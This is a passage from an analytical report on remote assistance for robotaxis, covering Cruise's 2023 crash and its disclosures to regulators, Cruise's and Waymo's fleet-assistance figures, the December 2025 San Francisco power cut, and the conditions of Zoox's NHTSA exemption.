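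Before a video meeting on 3 October, NHTSA asked Cruise whether the automated driving system or a remote assistant could tell that a pedestrian was trapped under the car. According to Cruise's notes, an official at the meeting asked whether remote assistance could detect this, then whether the sensors could too, and Wood answered yes to both questions.

Exponent's findings do not support the second answer. The software briefly detected the woman's legs while she was under the car, but never identified or tracked them. The first answer is more defensible, because her feet and lower legs were visible throughout in a wide-angle view from the left of the car, and an assistant looking at that view could have seen them. It is not publicly known whether the clip's four views included that one, and Wood may have been describing what staff could see after the car had stopped.

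Cruise could have established the facts that night. More than six hours after the crash, Wood used data held at the remote assistance centre to work out that the car had moved. Quinn Emanuel did not identify anyone else at Cruise who had opened the data by then. It also criticised the company for not speaking promptly to the assistants, who, it said, are the first to see Cruise's accidents.

By the morning of 3 October, senior managers knew about the dragging, but Cruise's press staff kept telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". In briefings that day for NHTSA and the California DMV, Wood played or tried to play a 45-second video that included the dragging, but his internet connection was poor and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The DMV's officials say they did not see that part. Cruise also left the dragging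 out of its first two written reports to NHTSA. On 24 October, the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits.

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that staff had intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It did not interview the regulators, so its finding about intent rests mainly on what Cruise staff remembered and wrote. Even if that finding is right, a Cruise statement from the period could be false, or leave out the most important fact, without anyone at the company correcting it. That possibility also applies to the figures Cruise released two weeks after the suspension.

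### Cruise's figures of November 2023

In early November 2023, the New York Times reported that a "vast operations staff" had supported Cruise's 400 cars, with 1.5 workers per vehicle. *Interesting GM Cruise robotaxi statistic*, a forum post by intercst, reproduces the passage. Citing two people familiar with the operation, the newspaper reported that workers intervened every 2.5 to five miles and frequently had to do something "to remotely control a car". Gizmodo remarked that the newspaper gave little detail about what this meant. The passage does not describe workers steering or braking, so it does not establish that Cruise's staff were remote drivers.

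Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, replied on the discussion site Hacker News. He wrote that Cruise's cars were "being remotely assisted" 2–4% of the time on average in complex urban environments. He said the newspaper's mileage figure referred to how often cars began a remote assistance session. Many sessions ended before a person had looked at anything, because cars often requested help before it was certain they needed it and then solved the problem alone. Many others were quick requests to confirm that the car could proceed. A smaller number took longer and involved "guiding the AV through tricky situations". Vogt saw little financial reason to reduce the total much further, given how useful human review was in certain situations.

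Cruise confirmed to CNBC that the comments were Vogt's and accurate. Cruise said a session began every four to five miles, not every 2.5. Typical causes were a blocked path, such as construction or a detour, and an object the car needed help identifying. According to the company, the assistant was providing "wayfinding intel to the AV, not controlling it remotely".

Cruise claimed that its assistants had at least two of the eight powers described earlier. They answered a question when they identified an object, and approved a manoeuvre when they confirmed that a car could proceed. "Guiding" and "wayfinding" could mean drawing a path, choosing another street, or both. Neither Vogt nor the spokesperson mentioned ordering a moving car to stop. They also did not explain whether a car could reject an answer, and "not controlling it remotely" does not make that clear.

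Missy Cummings, a George Mason University professor who had advised NHTSA on safety, told CNBC that having people on call to monitor autonomous vehicles was an industry standard. She was concerned about how companies used them, and mentioned an air traffic controller who may have fallen asleep on the job. She also wanted to know whether anyone in the operations centre had been notified of the October crash and what that person had done. Cruise preferred to wait for the reviews, and declined to say whether the crash had triggered a call to a remote assistant or whether an assistant had authorised the car's movement. The reviews, published in January 2024, ruled out authorisation by an assistant but left much of the rest unclear.

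### How a session every few miles can take up 2–4% of the time

The newspaper's figure and Vogt's are compatible, even though the first makes the cars seem to need constant help and the second makes the help seem negligible. Comparing them requires the cars' average speed, which Cruise did not give to CNBC. In a busy city, with time spent at traffic lights, 12 mph is a reasonable assumption. At that speed, a car takes 22.5 minutes to cover 4.5 miles, the middle of Cruise's range. If the car is in a session for 2% to 4% of that time, the average session lasts 27 to 54 seconds.

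The same calculation for other distances, still at 12 mph, gives:

| Miles between sessions | Minutes between sessions | Average session at 2% | Average session at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (lower end of the New York Times range) | 12.5 | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 4 | 20 | 24 seconds | 48 seconds |
| 4.5 | 22.5 | 27 seconds | 54 seconds |
| 5 | 25 | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |

The figures still fit together at a different speed. At 15 mph, a session every 4.5 miles would mean one every 18 minutes, each lasting between 22 and 43 seconds, which is plausible for a mixture of one-word answers and longer guidance. At 12 mph and 4.5 miles, a car would start between two and three sessions an hour, which matches the "few times an hour" in the blog post *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?*.

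Session lengths probably vary widely around the average. If sessions average 40 seconds and nine out of ten are over in 10 seconds, the tenth must last 310 seconds, or just over five minutes. A passenger could notice nothing on several trips, then sit through a long wait on the next one.

The numbers are consistent with one another, but they could still be wrong. Quinn Emanuel excluded the safety of Cruise's cars and operations from its review, and Exponent did not review the company's wider safety systems. Cruise is therefore the only source for the 2–4% figure. The mileage has slightly better support, because the ranges given by Cruise and the newspaper's two sources overlap between four and five miles. The sources' lower figure of 2.5 miles might come from a harder district or an earlier period, but nobody has explained it publicly.

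The blog post also argues that frequent requests are not a safety matter, even if they look bad. That is fair when a car needs a detour around roadworks, but less convincing for what Vogt called "quick confirmation requests", since a car waiting for confirmation to proceed could be about to enter a junction. The percentage of time spent on remote assistance is a poor measure of the assistants' influence, because an assistant who takes two seconds to approve a turn into oncoming traffic adds almost nothing to it.

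Small error rates also add up across a fleet. If all 400 cars were running at 12 mph, they would start more than a thousand sessions an hour. By Vogt's account, many of these would end without a person's involvement. But if half reached an assistant, and assistants answered one in a thousand wrongly, the fleet would receive a wrong answer about every two hours.

### Workers per car and assistants per car

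The New York Times reported that Cruise had 1.5 workers per vehicle. Cruise told CNBC that it had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. The first ratio is more than 20 times the second, but both could be true because they cover different groups of workers and were calculated differently.

Cruise's figure covers only remote assistants and appears to count only those on duty at a given moment, which works out to 20 to 27 people for 400 cars. The newspaper's figure covers the whole operations staff, about 600 people for 400 cars, and presumably includes those who are off duty.

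The shift pattern accounts for part of the gap. Keeping one desk staffed around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays or sickness. If every car ran all day and night, 20 to 27 desks would need about 85 to 115 assistants, which is between 0.2 and 0.3 per car and less than a fifth of the 600.

Cruise's ratio of assistants to cars is also consistent with its other figures. If an assistant had 15 cars, each in session 2% of the time, the assistant would be busy for 30% of a shift. With 20 cars at 4%, that rises to 80%. The true load would be lighter because the cars closed many sessions themselves. But at the upper end, an assistant with a fixed set of cars would often be helping one when another sent a request. To answer 98% of sessions within three seconds, Cruise would then need to pass requests to whichever assistant was free.

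The newspaper gives the figure of 1.5 workers per vehicle and then describes what "the workers" did when a car sent a signal, so a reader could easily think more than one person monitored each car. The passage does not list the other jobs, but driverless taxis need many field workers. On the night of the crash, for example, the first of Cruise's field crews reached 5th Street within 15 minutes.

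## 2024 and 2025: Waymo's public explanation and the San Francisco power cut

The Cruise car had moved before any remote assistant could respond. Three months later, in January 2024, a Waymo car, also in San Francisco, entered a junction on a red light, reportedly because a remote assistant had told it to.

NHTSA (2024) published the crash report that Waymo filed. At 10:52 one morning, the car was stopped at a red light at a junction when it started forward. As it entered the junction, it detected a moped coming from the side and braked. The moped's rider braked too, fell on the wet road and slid to a stop in front of the car, which had stopped by then. The two vehicles did not touch, and nobody reported an injury. Waymo filed the report because its passenger said the moped might be damaged.

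The published narrative, which contains redactions, does not explain why the car set off and does not mention remote staff. Waymo reported that the ADS was driving and listed the driver or operator type on the form as "None". Koopman, citing a Forbes article, attributes the movement to an incorrect command from a remote operator. A company filing to a federal regulator therefore supports the account of the red light and the fall, but the public evidence for the assistant's mistake is second-hand. The two accounts are compatible because, under J3016, a car that acts on an assistant's wrong answer is still driving itself, so a company can complete the form correctly without mentioning the mistake.

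It is also unclear what the command was. The assistant may have misread the colour of the light, looked at the wrong light, or approved a movement the car had proposed. In any of these cases, the car accepted an instruction that broke a traffic rule and then braked for a vehicle its sensors could detect. Its collision check prevented contact, but the rider had presumably already reacted to the car.

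### Waymo's blog post of May 2024

On 21 May 2024, Waymo published a detailed description of its remote assistance, which it then called fleet response. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares the service to phoning a friend. The car contacts an agent for extra information about its surroundings and keeps using its own sensors while it waits and after the reply arrives. If the scene changes before the reply arrives, the car may no longer need it.

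Agents see live video from the car's exterior cameras beside a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected. They can also rewind the video to see how the situation arose. Google's engineers had described both features in patents, and the post is evidence that Waymo put them into service. Waymo does not say whether agents hear sound from the street or how delayed the video is.

Most of the communication is questions and answers. In Waymo's example, a car approaches roadworks with an unusual arrangement of cones and sends an agent a question about which lane the cones are meant to close. The agent identifies the lane, and the car's software determines how to drive past.

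In more ambiguous situations, an agent can influence the car's path in three ways:

- The agent marks a lane as closed. This affects the path indirectly, by removing an option.
- The agent asks the car to use a particular lane.
- The agent proposes a path for the car to consider. Waymo reserves this for the most complex cases.

Suppose cones block the right-hand lane of a three-lane road. If the agent marks that lane as closed, the car chooses between the other two. If the agent requests the left-hand lane, the agent has made that choice, but the car still decides when and how sharply to move over. An agent who proposes a path also suggests where in the lane the car should drive, or whether it should leave the marked lanes. The agent decides more at each step, though Waymo maintains that the car evaluates the input and controls the driving throughout.

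Waymo does not explain how a car evaluates the help it receives. The company says only that a car may stop, even after receiving help, if it determines that stopping is safest. The car may then set off again by itself or need a roadside crew to collect it.

One of the post's two videos shows cars driving in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles without help from fleet response. In the other, a car delays following a suggested path because of a cyclist. This supports Waymo's claim that a suggestion does not override the car's own checks. But the car can detect a cyclist for itself, so the clip does not show what happens when an agent gives a wrong answer about a traffic light. Waymo also chose the footage, so it does not indicate how often cars delay or reject a path.

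The post does not mention the red-light case from four months earlier or the wrong guidance in Chandler in 2021. It also gives no figure for how often cars call for help. Waymo says its cars resolve the "vast majority of such situations" without assistance, but these could include every request that a car withdrew before anyone answered. Cruise's figures had problems too, but they at least gave outsiders a percentage and a mileage to examine. Waymo also left out how many agents it employed and where they worked, and their location became an issue in the Senate in February 2026.

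Waymo also does not say whether staff can start an exchange, for example by ordering a moving car to stop, pull over or return to its depot. In every example it gives, the car contacts the agent. It does not describe cars waiting for an agent's approval before crossing a junction with dead traffic lights, either. Both matters became important nineteen months later, in the San Francisco power cut.

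Some commentators think the post was sufficient disclosure. In *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, Miller (2026) points out that Waymo had explained its use of remote staff long before senators objected to it. He compares a robotaxi's request for help to a taxi driver radioing a dispatcher or a lorry driver consulting a fleet manager about the weather. He also argues that a car that recognises the limits of its understanding is better designed than one that guesses. But he criticises Waymo and the rest of the industry for preferring not to draw attention to their remote staff.

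Miller is right that Waymo did not hide that it used remote assistance. His comparison with taxis is less persuasive for some of the questions that cars send. A taxi driver who radios a dispatcher about a closed road can still see whether the next light is red, whereas a robotaxi may request help because it cannot determine the light's color. The post disclosed that agents existed and roughly what they did, but not how often they were wrong.

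### Koopman's objection and Waymo's position

Because Koopman considers such help part of driving, he also objects to how companies assign responsibility for it. They say that the onboard computer is responsible for safety, so a remote assistant who gives bad advice is not. But a computer cannot be punished, and an assistant whose answer caused harm may live in another country. Koopman imagines a car in Oklahoma killing a pedestrian after a careless assistant abroad has told it to proceed. Oklahoma law treats the ADS as responsible for breaking road rules, which in Koopman's view would leave nobody accountable for the death.

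Koopman offers two remedies. He prefers to make the manufacturer liable for any negligent driving while its computer is engaged, including when the computer accepts bad advice. If the computer cannot handle a situation, a qualified human driver should take over completely. The alternative is to hold the assistants responsible, which would require driving licences, performance monitoring and enough information to judge the scene. He advises against this because he expects companies to let their employees take the blame for faults in the system.

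He wants states to require records that identify the person involved in each remote exchange, whichever remedy they choose. Such a record would have been useful in the red-light case, where the public has neither the question the car sent nor the assistant's reply.

Waymo said in the 2024 post, and again the following year, that the car does not rely solely on an agent's input and is in control at all times. This addresses the charge that agents drive the cars, but it is a weaker response to the charge that their mistakes can cause harm, because a car can consider other information and still act on an agent's false answer.

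The two positions are close on liability. If the car was in control in January 2024, then the car ran the red light, and Waymo should answer for a system that accepted a bad instruction. Koopman's preferred remedy would also make Waymo answerable. In practice, the positions differ on whether assistants' work needs the safeguards that apply to driving.

### What TÜV SÜD audited

Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its remote assistance and safety case programmes over several months. Through the safety case programme, Waymo assembles its argument and evidence that its cars are safe enough to operate without a driver.

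The auditors reviewed how Waymo trains its remote assistance staff and how those staff work, and spent several days on site watching operations. They compared the programme with the AVSC's best practice on remote assistance and, according to Waymo, confirmed that the company's policies and practices adhered to it.

This was a stronger check than a company's description of itself, because outsiders watched the work. But Waymo's announcement contains no audit report, error rate, response time or list of shortcomings. It does not say which site the auditors visited, how many exchanges they watched, or whether they tested a car with deliberately wrong answers. It repeats that the car is in control at all times but does not say that the auditors tested this claim.

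The choice of standard also limits what the result can show. The AVSC does not treat remote assistance as safety-critical, so a company could follow its best practice fully and still have no good defence against a remote assistant who confidently gives a wrong answer about a red light.

Waymo said that the audit verified "over a decade of engineering rigor and operational excellence", which is a much broader claim than adherence to one best practice. TÜV SÜD had previously evaluated Waymo's programme for working with police and firefighters. A month after the announcement, a power cut put heavy demands on both the remote assistants and the telephone line that emergency services use to reach Waymo.

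### The power cut of 20 December 2025

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the affected area. Fortune (2025) described videos of Waymo cars stopping at junctions with their hazard lights flashing, including some that stood in the middle while other drivers swerved around them.

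Waymo published its first detailed account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), three days later. It explains that Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and they take turns to cross, but that a car may also request a "confirmation check" before it proceeds. According to the company, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a surge in requests created a backlog and delayed some replies.

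Waymo (2026) added numbers and times in a filing to the CPUC on 30 January. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed two weeks later on behalf of the city's transport, fire, police and emergency departments, describes the same hours from the city's side. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reproduces texts between the mayor and Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana. Together they give this sequence:

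| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12 noon | The first traffic lights go dark | Waymo |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 3 pm | City dispatchers begin calling Waymo's hotline | SFMTA |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual volume | Waymo |
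| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Mawakana about a car blocking a fire engine | Mass Transit |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its passenger service | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars | SFMTA |
| 8:24 pm | Mawakana texts the mayor that the locations he reported are clear | Mass Transit |

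Waymo told the CPUC that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. The city's records show that Waymo cars were causing problems during those hours, though not necessarily because of the signals. Firefighters had to move one car at 2:20, so a backlog that began at about 5:00 cannot have been the cause.

### How the requests built up

A car that had requested confirmation did not move until an agent replied. Waymo described this as a cautious way to avoid entering a junction wrongly, and said that replies usually came quickly. During the power cut, the same rule left cars standing at junctions they were designed to cross by themselves.

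In its May 2024 post, Waymo emphasised that the car is in control at all times. During the power cut, the cars did control their own steering and braking, but the claim was misleading about the decision to proceed. If a car must wait for a remote agent's approval before it moves, the agent can veto the movement, and a late reply keeps the car waiting just as a refusal would.

Waymo has not published the number of requests or the length of the queue, but invented numbers can illustrate how quickly a backlog forms. Suppose 300 cars share 20 agents, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds, so the agents can answer 40 requests a minute. If each car needs help once every ten minutes of driving, the cars send about 30 requests a minute, and few wait long.

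Now suppose more signals fail and the need for help doubles, so that each car needs it after only five minutes of driving. Without delays, the cars would send 60 requests a minute, which is more than the agents can answer. The queue grows until each car stands still for two and a half minutes after every five minutes of driving. On average, 100 of the 300 cars are then stationary at any moment, blocking junctions, whereas before the delay was barely noticeable.

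The calculation leaves out how the stationary cars affected one another. Bryant Walker Smith, who had criticised Waymo's handling of the Chandler stranding, noticed in the pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he suggests that staff may need to release particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. If an agent answers the oldest request, that car may still be unable to move because the one in front is waiting for a reply.

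Before Waymo gave its own explanation, Smith also considered that a wireless network failure might have cut the cars off from their agents, or that the cars might have rejected all the agents' recommendations. In its filing, Waymo attributed the late replies to the volume of requests and did not report that cars rejected the recommendations. A backlog of requests is therefore the best-supported explanation, though the evidence for it comes from Waymo.

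The episode is also relevant to what counts as full automation. J3016 accepts a stop in a traffic lane as a minimal risk condition, but Smith has argued for four years that the standard should set a minimum for what qualifies. He thinks Level 3 may be a more accurate label for a car that pauses in an active lane to wait for advice when a human driver would not. At that level, the system relies on a human to take over when it cannot continue.

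### What the stoppage figures mean

At a CPUC conference on 9 January, Waymo's representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company claimed at the conference that its stoppage data was confidential, then released some of it three weeks later.

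Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", which the CPUC defines as stops of at least 120 seconds in which a car cannot proceed without outside assistance. More than 96% ended with the car driving on autonomously, and in the rest people had to retrieve it.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage. But it mistakes stops for cars when it says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. There were about two stops for every car in the area, and some cars may not have stopped at all.

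Waymo says that the 1,593 stops include some caused by congestion, other drivers and routine traffic conditions, so not all of them are evidence of the confirmation backlog. It also notes that nobody can be certain a car needed the help it received unless an expert reviews the case. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, fewer than a quarter of the 7,000 crossings would have involved a stop.

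However, the 96% of stops that ended without a manual retrieval could still have been long or disruptive. A car that blocked an ambulance for half an hour and then drove off would count among them. Even if every stop lasted only two minutes, the minimum under the definition, the cars would have been stationary for about 53 hours in total. The true total must be higher, but outsiders cannot calculate it because Waymo did not release the length or location of each stop.

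SFMTA found 42 separate reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, one of which ran 41 minutes late. The agency thinks its count is too low because staff were busy with the emergency and were not keeping records about robotaxis. It also warns that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

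Waymo knew of two cases of emergency workers moving its cars, while the city documented at least four cases of them moving driverless vehicles. The difference is unsurprising after a chaotic evening, but it is a reason not to rely on the company's filing alone.

### The emergency hotline

City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between roughly 3 pm and 8 pm and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the line. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. During a fire near Grant Avenue, the city sent two messages asking robotaxi companies to avoid the area, but a Waymo car still blocked a fire crew. A dispatcher was waiting on the hotline 21 minutes after the first message.

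The AVSC separates talking to emergency services from assisting the ADS. But according to SFCTA's summary of a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo said the surge in assistance requests during the power cut also slowed answers on the hotline. Waymo may have used some of the same people for both jobs, or one overloaded team may have delayed another. In either case, the hotline is least dependable when many cars are stuck at once.

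SFMTA's filing also describes how firefighters deal with a robotaxi in their way. They try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's exterior speaker or microphone. If the company's representative cannot "remotely reposition the vehicle", the company may release the car for a firefighter to move. The wording suggests that the city believes remote staff can sometimes move a car. That could mean proposing a path for the ADS to follow, which would be consistent with Waymo's account, but the filing does not specify.

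A failure similar to December's had already occurred on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response. Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text. At the March hearing, Waymo's incident response manager, Sam Cooper, said the company "did not perform well in that regard" in December, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

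### Instructions to the whole fleet

Waymo says that when it suspended its service, it directed the fleet to pull over and park so that it could return the cars to its depots in waves. Staff thus did more than answer questions from individual cars. Mawakana told the mayor that all cars had pulled over or were heading back to base. She added that pulling over might sometimes be better because of the congestion.

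Waymo staff can therefore initiate contact with cars and tell many at once to stop or go somewhere else. This covers two of the eight powers described earlier, changing the route and ordering a pull-over, neither of which appears in the May 2024 post. Sending an empty taxi to a depot is ordinary dispatching, but ordering a car to pull over is closer to requesting a minimal risk condition.

Waymo has not explained which team sent the orders, or whether a car could delay or refuse them. The orders took time to have an effect. Cooper told supervisors that Waymo kept some passengers' trips running because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Reports to the city peaked after the suspension, when cars were still trying to leave streets that were already full.

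San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he had called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road immediately, and that the company complied, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). His first recorded text came nine minutes before the suspension. Waymo presents the suspension as its own response to the conditions, and the published times do not show how much the mayor's intervention contributed.

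### What Waymo changed

Waymo said in December that it had introduced its confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. By the end of January, it had set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, so staff can act sooner. It had also built a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there extra context and should reduce the number of requests they send.

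The regional mark lets staff give one answer for a whole area instead of answering for each junction, so one mistake can now affect many junctions. If staff mark too wide an area, every car inside it receives the same misleading context, including cars at junctions where the lights still work. The potential harm depends on whether a car gives more weight to the mark or to a working light that it can see, and Waymo has not said which.

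At a NHTSA forum in March 2026, Waymo attorney Allison Drutchas said the usual extra check became counterproductive when so many signals failed together. In Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026), she says that in some areas or at some times the car should "trust its opinion and proceed", even if remote assistance has not replied. The car would treat the junction as a four-way stop and give way to other traffic.

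This would prevent much of the queue, and it is hard to defend a rule that makes a car block a junction while it waits for permission to do something it can already do. But it would also remove a human check on the car's mistakes. A car that mistook a working red light for a dead one would stop, find a gap and cross on red without anyone having a chance to object. Waymo is confident that its cars recognise dead signals in most situations, which is plausible given the thousands of crossings, but it has not released an error rate.

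Software changes also do not guarantee that enough staff will be available in the next emergency. At the March hearing, Waymo described more training for hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to handle first, but it declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars or to say when it would increase its capacity. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings calls for federal rules that require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, and Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake.

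San Francisco has similarly asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and exercises in which the company and the city test those plans together, on the road if necessary. Waymo told the CPUC that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's rulemaking needed to address.

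## 2024 and 2025: Zoox's demonstrations and its federal exemption

When remote staff could not free a Waymo or Cruise car, somebody could usually get in and drive it away. Nobody can do that with a Zoox robotaxi, because it has no steering wheel or pedals. In July 2024, Zoox's chief executive, Aicha Evans, said the worst case was that remote assistance would fail and a stuck robotaxi would need a tow (Fortune, 2024). A failure of remote assistance can therefore delay Zoox longer than it would delay a company whose cars have a driver's seat.

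### What Zoox showed in 2024

In March 2024, Zoox was testing its service on its own employees in Foster City, California, and Las Vegas. Oitzman (2024), in *Zoox gets ready to launch robotaxi service in Las Vegas*, reported that staff watched every ride in real time because the robotaxi had no steering wheel or safety driver. He wrote that they "do not teledrive", but they monitor the car's surroundings and its planned turns, stops and junction crossings. In an emergency, they can tell the car how to respond and where to go.

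Zoox's staff could thus start an exchange themselves, whereas in every example in Waymo's blog post two months later, the car contacted the agent. A person who watches each ride may also notice a mistake the car has not detected. Oitzman did not report how many rides one person watched at a time. He described a tour of a robotaxi at a trade show rather than a visit to the control room, so his article is best read as Zoox's own account.

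The New York Times described one of these powers in more detail in September 2024, in a passage quoted in NextDraft's newsletter item *Me and My RC*. When a robotaxi reaches unfamiliar roadworks, a technician in the command centre gets a short message on screen. The technician draws a line with the mouse and sends the car "a new route to follow around the construction zone".

Sending a line around roadworks is closer to drawing a path, the fourth of the eight powers described earlier, than to setting a route, as the newspaper calls it. It resembles the design in Zoox's 2019 patent application, though there the assistant places separate waypoints. The newsletter asks whether passengers are basically riding in remote-control cars. They are not if the car still chooses its speed and brakes for obstacles, as it does in the patent application. But the quoted passage ends when the technician sends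 the line, so it does not show whether the car checks the line or can reject it.

Zoox's job titles also leave it unclear whether its remote staff drive the vehicles or assist them. *Shift Lead, TeleOperations*, a Zoox job advertisement online in June 2024, calls the workers both "tacticians" and "remote operators". "Teleoperation" often means remote driving, but the advertisement describes the work as supplying "real-time remote human context" in complex scenarios, which sounds more like assistance.

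In December 2024, Zoox made a much firmer statement to the CPUC. It wrote that because the robotaxi has no manual driving controls or driver's seat, "it can only be operated by" the ADS on board (Zoox, 2024). The company was asking to skip inspections of parts the robotaxi lacks, such as windscreen wipers and a speedometer, so it had little reason to discuss unusual ways of moving a stranded car. Federal regulators described one such method in August 2025.

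### How Zoox came to need an exemption

Cars sold or used in the United States must meet federal safety standards, some of which assume a human driver. Zoox had certified that its robotaxi met them. NHTSA disagreed and opened an inquiry. It read the standards as requiring certain hand and foot controls, windscreen wipers and mirrors.

Zoox asked for an exemption in June 2025 to end the dispute, while maintaining that it had certified the robotaxi in good faith. It proposed a free demonstration service for invited passengers. In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), Zoox lists "teleguidance" among the jobs it does itself and promises that the robotaxis will remain in its "direct control at all times". In context, "direct control" means that Zoox owns and runs its fleet instead of selling cars to others, so the phrase is not evidence of remote driving.

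NHTSA granted the exemption on 4 August 2025, announcing it as the first demonstration exemption for American-built automated vehicles, and then closed its inquiry. According to NHTSA, every purpose-built Zoox robotaxi on US public roads was by then running under the exemption, so its conditions applied to them all.

The exemption letter has 28 conditions, and NHTSA could suspend or revoke the permission if Zoox broke one. This makes the letter stronger evidence of what Zoox had to do than most company statements are. It is also easier to interpret, because NHTSA (2025) uses J3016's definitions of remote assistance and remote driving. The letter is weaker evidence that the staff did the work well, because it describes the tacticians' work "as represented in your request" and does not mention a test of their performance.

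### A duty to watch and a power to stop

Condition 5 allows trained Zoox employees to give remote assistance, as long as they work in the way the letter and Zoox's application describe. Condition 17 requires Zoox to train its assistants and field staff in passenger safety and emergencies, and to monitor their performance at least as often as it promised in the application. NHTSA withheld the application's attachments from the public, so outsiders cannot tell how often that is.

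Condition 7 is more demanding. Zoox may run its robotaxis only while a trained assistant is on duty, attentive at all times and ready to make each vehicle "stop, remain stopped, or pull over". Ordering a stop is the sixth of the eight powers, but NHTSA also requires assistants to be ready to use it. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the AVSC's view that remote assistance is not safety-critical, because NHTSA would have little reason to require constant attention from assistants if their work did not affect safety.

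The power can help when the ADS has failed to detect a problem. In July 2026, for example, Zoox recalled its 105 robotaxis for a software update because they might not detect heavy smoke, particularly during an emergency, according to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2026). Condition 13 forbids driving in heavy smoke, and an assistant who sees smoke on camera that the robotaxi has not detected can order it to stop.

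A stop order is much less useful against a sudden danger. Exponent's study of the Cruise crash used a reaction time of two to three seconds for drivers at night. If an assistant takes that long to react, a robotaxi at 25 mph travels about 75 to 110 feet before the order leaves the control room. At 45 mph, the highest limit the letter allows, it travels about 130 to 200 feet. Network delay and braking add to these distances. An assistant could keep a robotaxi out of a flooded street, but would usually be too late to protect a pedestrian who steps off the kerb.

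The published text of condition 7 sets no limit on how many robotaxis one assistant may watch. It refers to "a trained remote assistant", so one person might be enough for several cars, though that person would have to be ready to stop each of them. NHTSA does not specify whether a robotaxi may delay the stop or fail to carry it out. The assistant's role is to "initiate" the stop, which suggests that the ADS then chooses the place and does the braking.

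Condition 11 requires that either the ADS or the remote assistant be able at all times to sound a horn or another warning that people can hear from at least 200 feet away. J3016 counts sounding the horn as part of the driving task, so on a literal reading, a tactician who sounds it at a reversing lorry is briefly a remote driver. Hardly anyone would use the term that way, and NHTSA evidently did not, but a tactician could perform a small part of the driving task without steering.

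### Who drives during "Rovebot operation"

Condition 6 permits remote driving, but only to recover or reposition a robotaxi or for other short field operations. Zoox calls this "Rovebot operation". NHTSA uses "remote driving" in J3016's sense, which means that a person drives the vehicle. This appears to contradict Zoox's statement to Senator Markey, in a March 2026 letter, that its tacticians never drive.

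Condition 10 makes a contradiction less likely. It requires Zoox to have field staff ready to travel to any robotaxi while the service is running. These workers must have "a means to take control of the Vehicle as specified in Condition 6" so that they can move it somewhere safe. The remote drivers NHTSA had in mind therefore include people who have gone to the car.

J3016 applies the term "remote driver" to anyone who drives a vehicle without sitting at its own controls, even within sight of it. A Zoox robotaxi has no such controls, so a worker who moves it manually has to use some other device. The letter does not describe the device, but a worker walking beside the robotaxi with a handheld controller would be a remote driver under that definition.

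Zoox's instructions for police and firefighters also suggest that its on-site support team can normally move a working robotaxi without a tow truck. Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025), updated the month after the exemption, says that responders must tow a robotaxi that cannot move under its own power. If nobody from the support team is available, responders may instead push it with the bumper of their own vehicle, at some risk to the robotaxi's sensors.

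Most likely, field staff drive the robotaxi over short distances and tacticians only assist. Zoox's statement about its tacticians would then be true but easy to misunderstand, because staff with a different job title can drive the robotaxi.

However, the published text does not rule out tacticians driving the car. Condition 10 requires field staff to have the means to take control but does not reserve it for them, and condition 6 does not name who may use it. NHTSA redacted the lines that follow the word "Rovebot". Those lines might limit the speed or distance, or require the driver to be within sight of the car.

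Zoox's statement to the CPUC is harder to defend. If the robotaxi could "only be operated by" its ADS in December 2024, nobody could have moved it manually. Zoox may have added Rovebot operation afterwards, or it may have meant only journeys with passengers. The second explanation seems more likely because the letter was about wipers and mirrors, but the statement was still broader than necessary.

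### Powers over a stationary robotaxi

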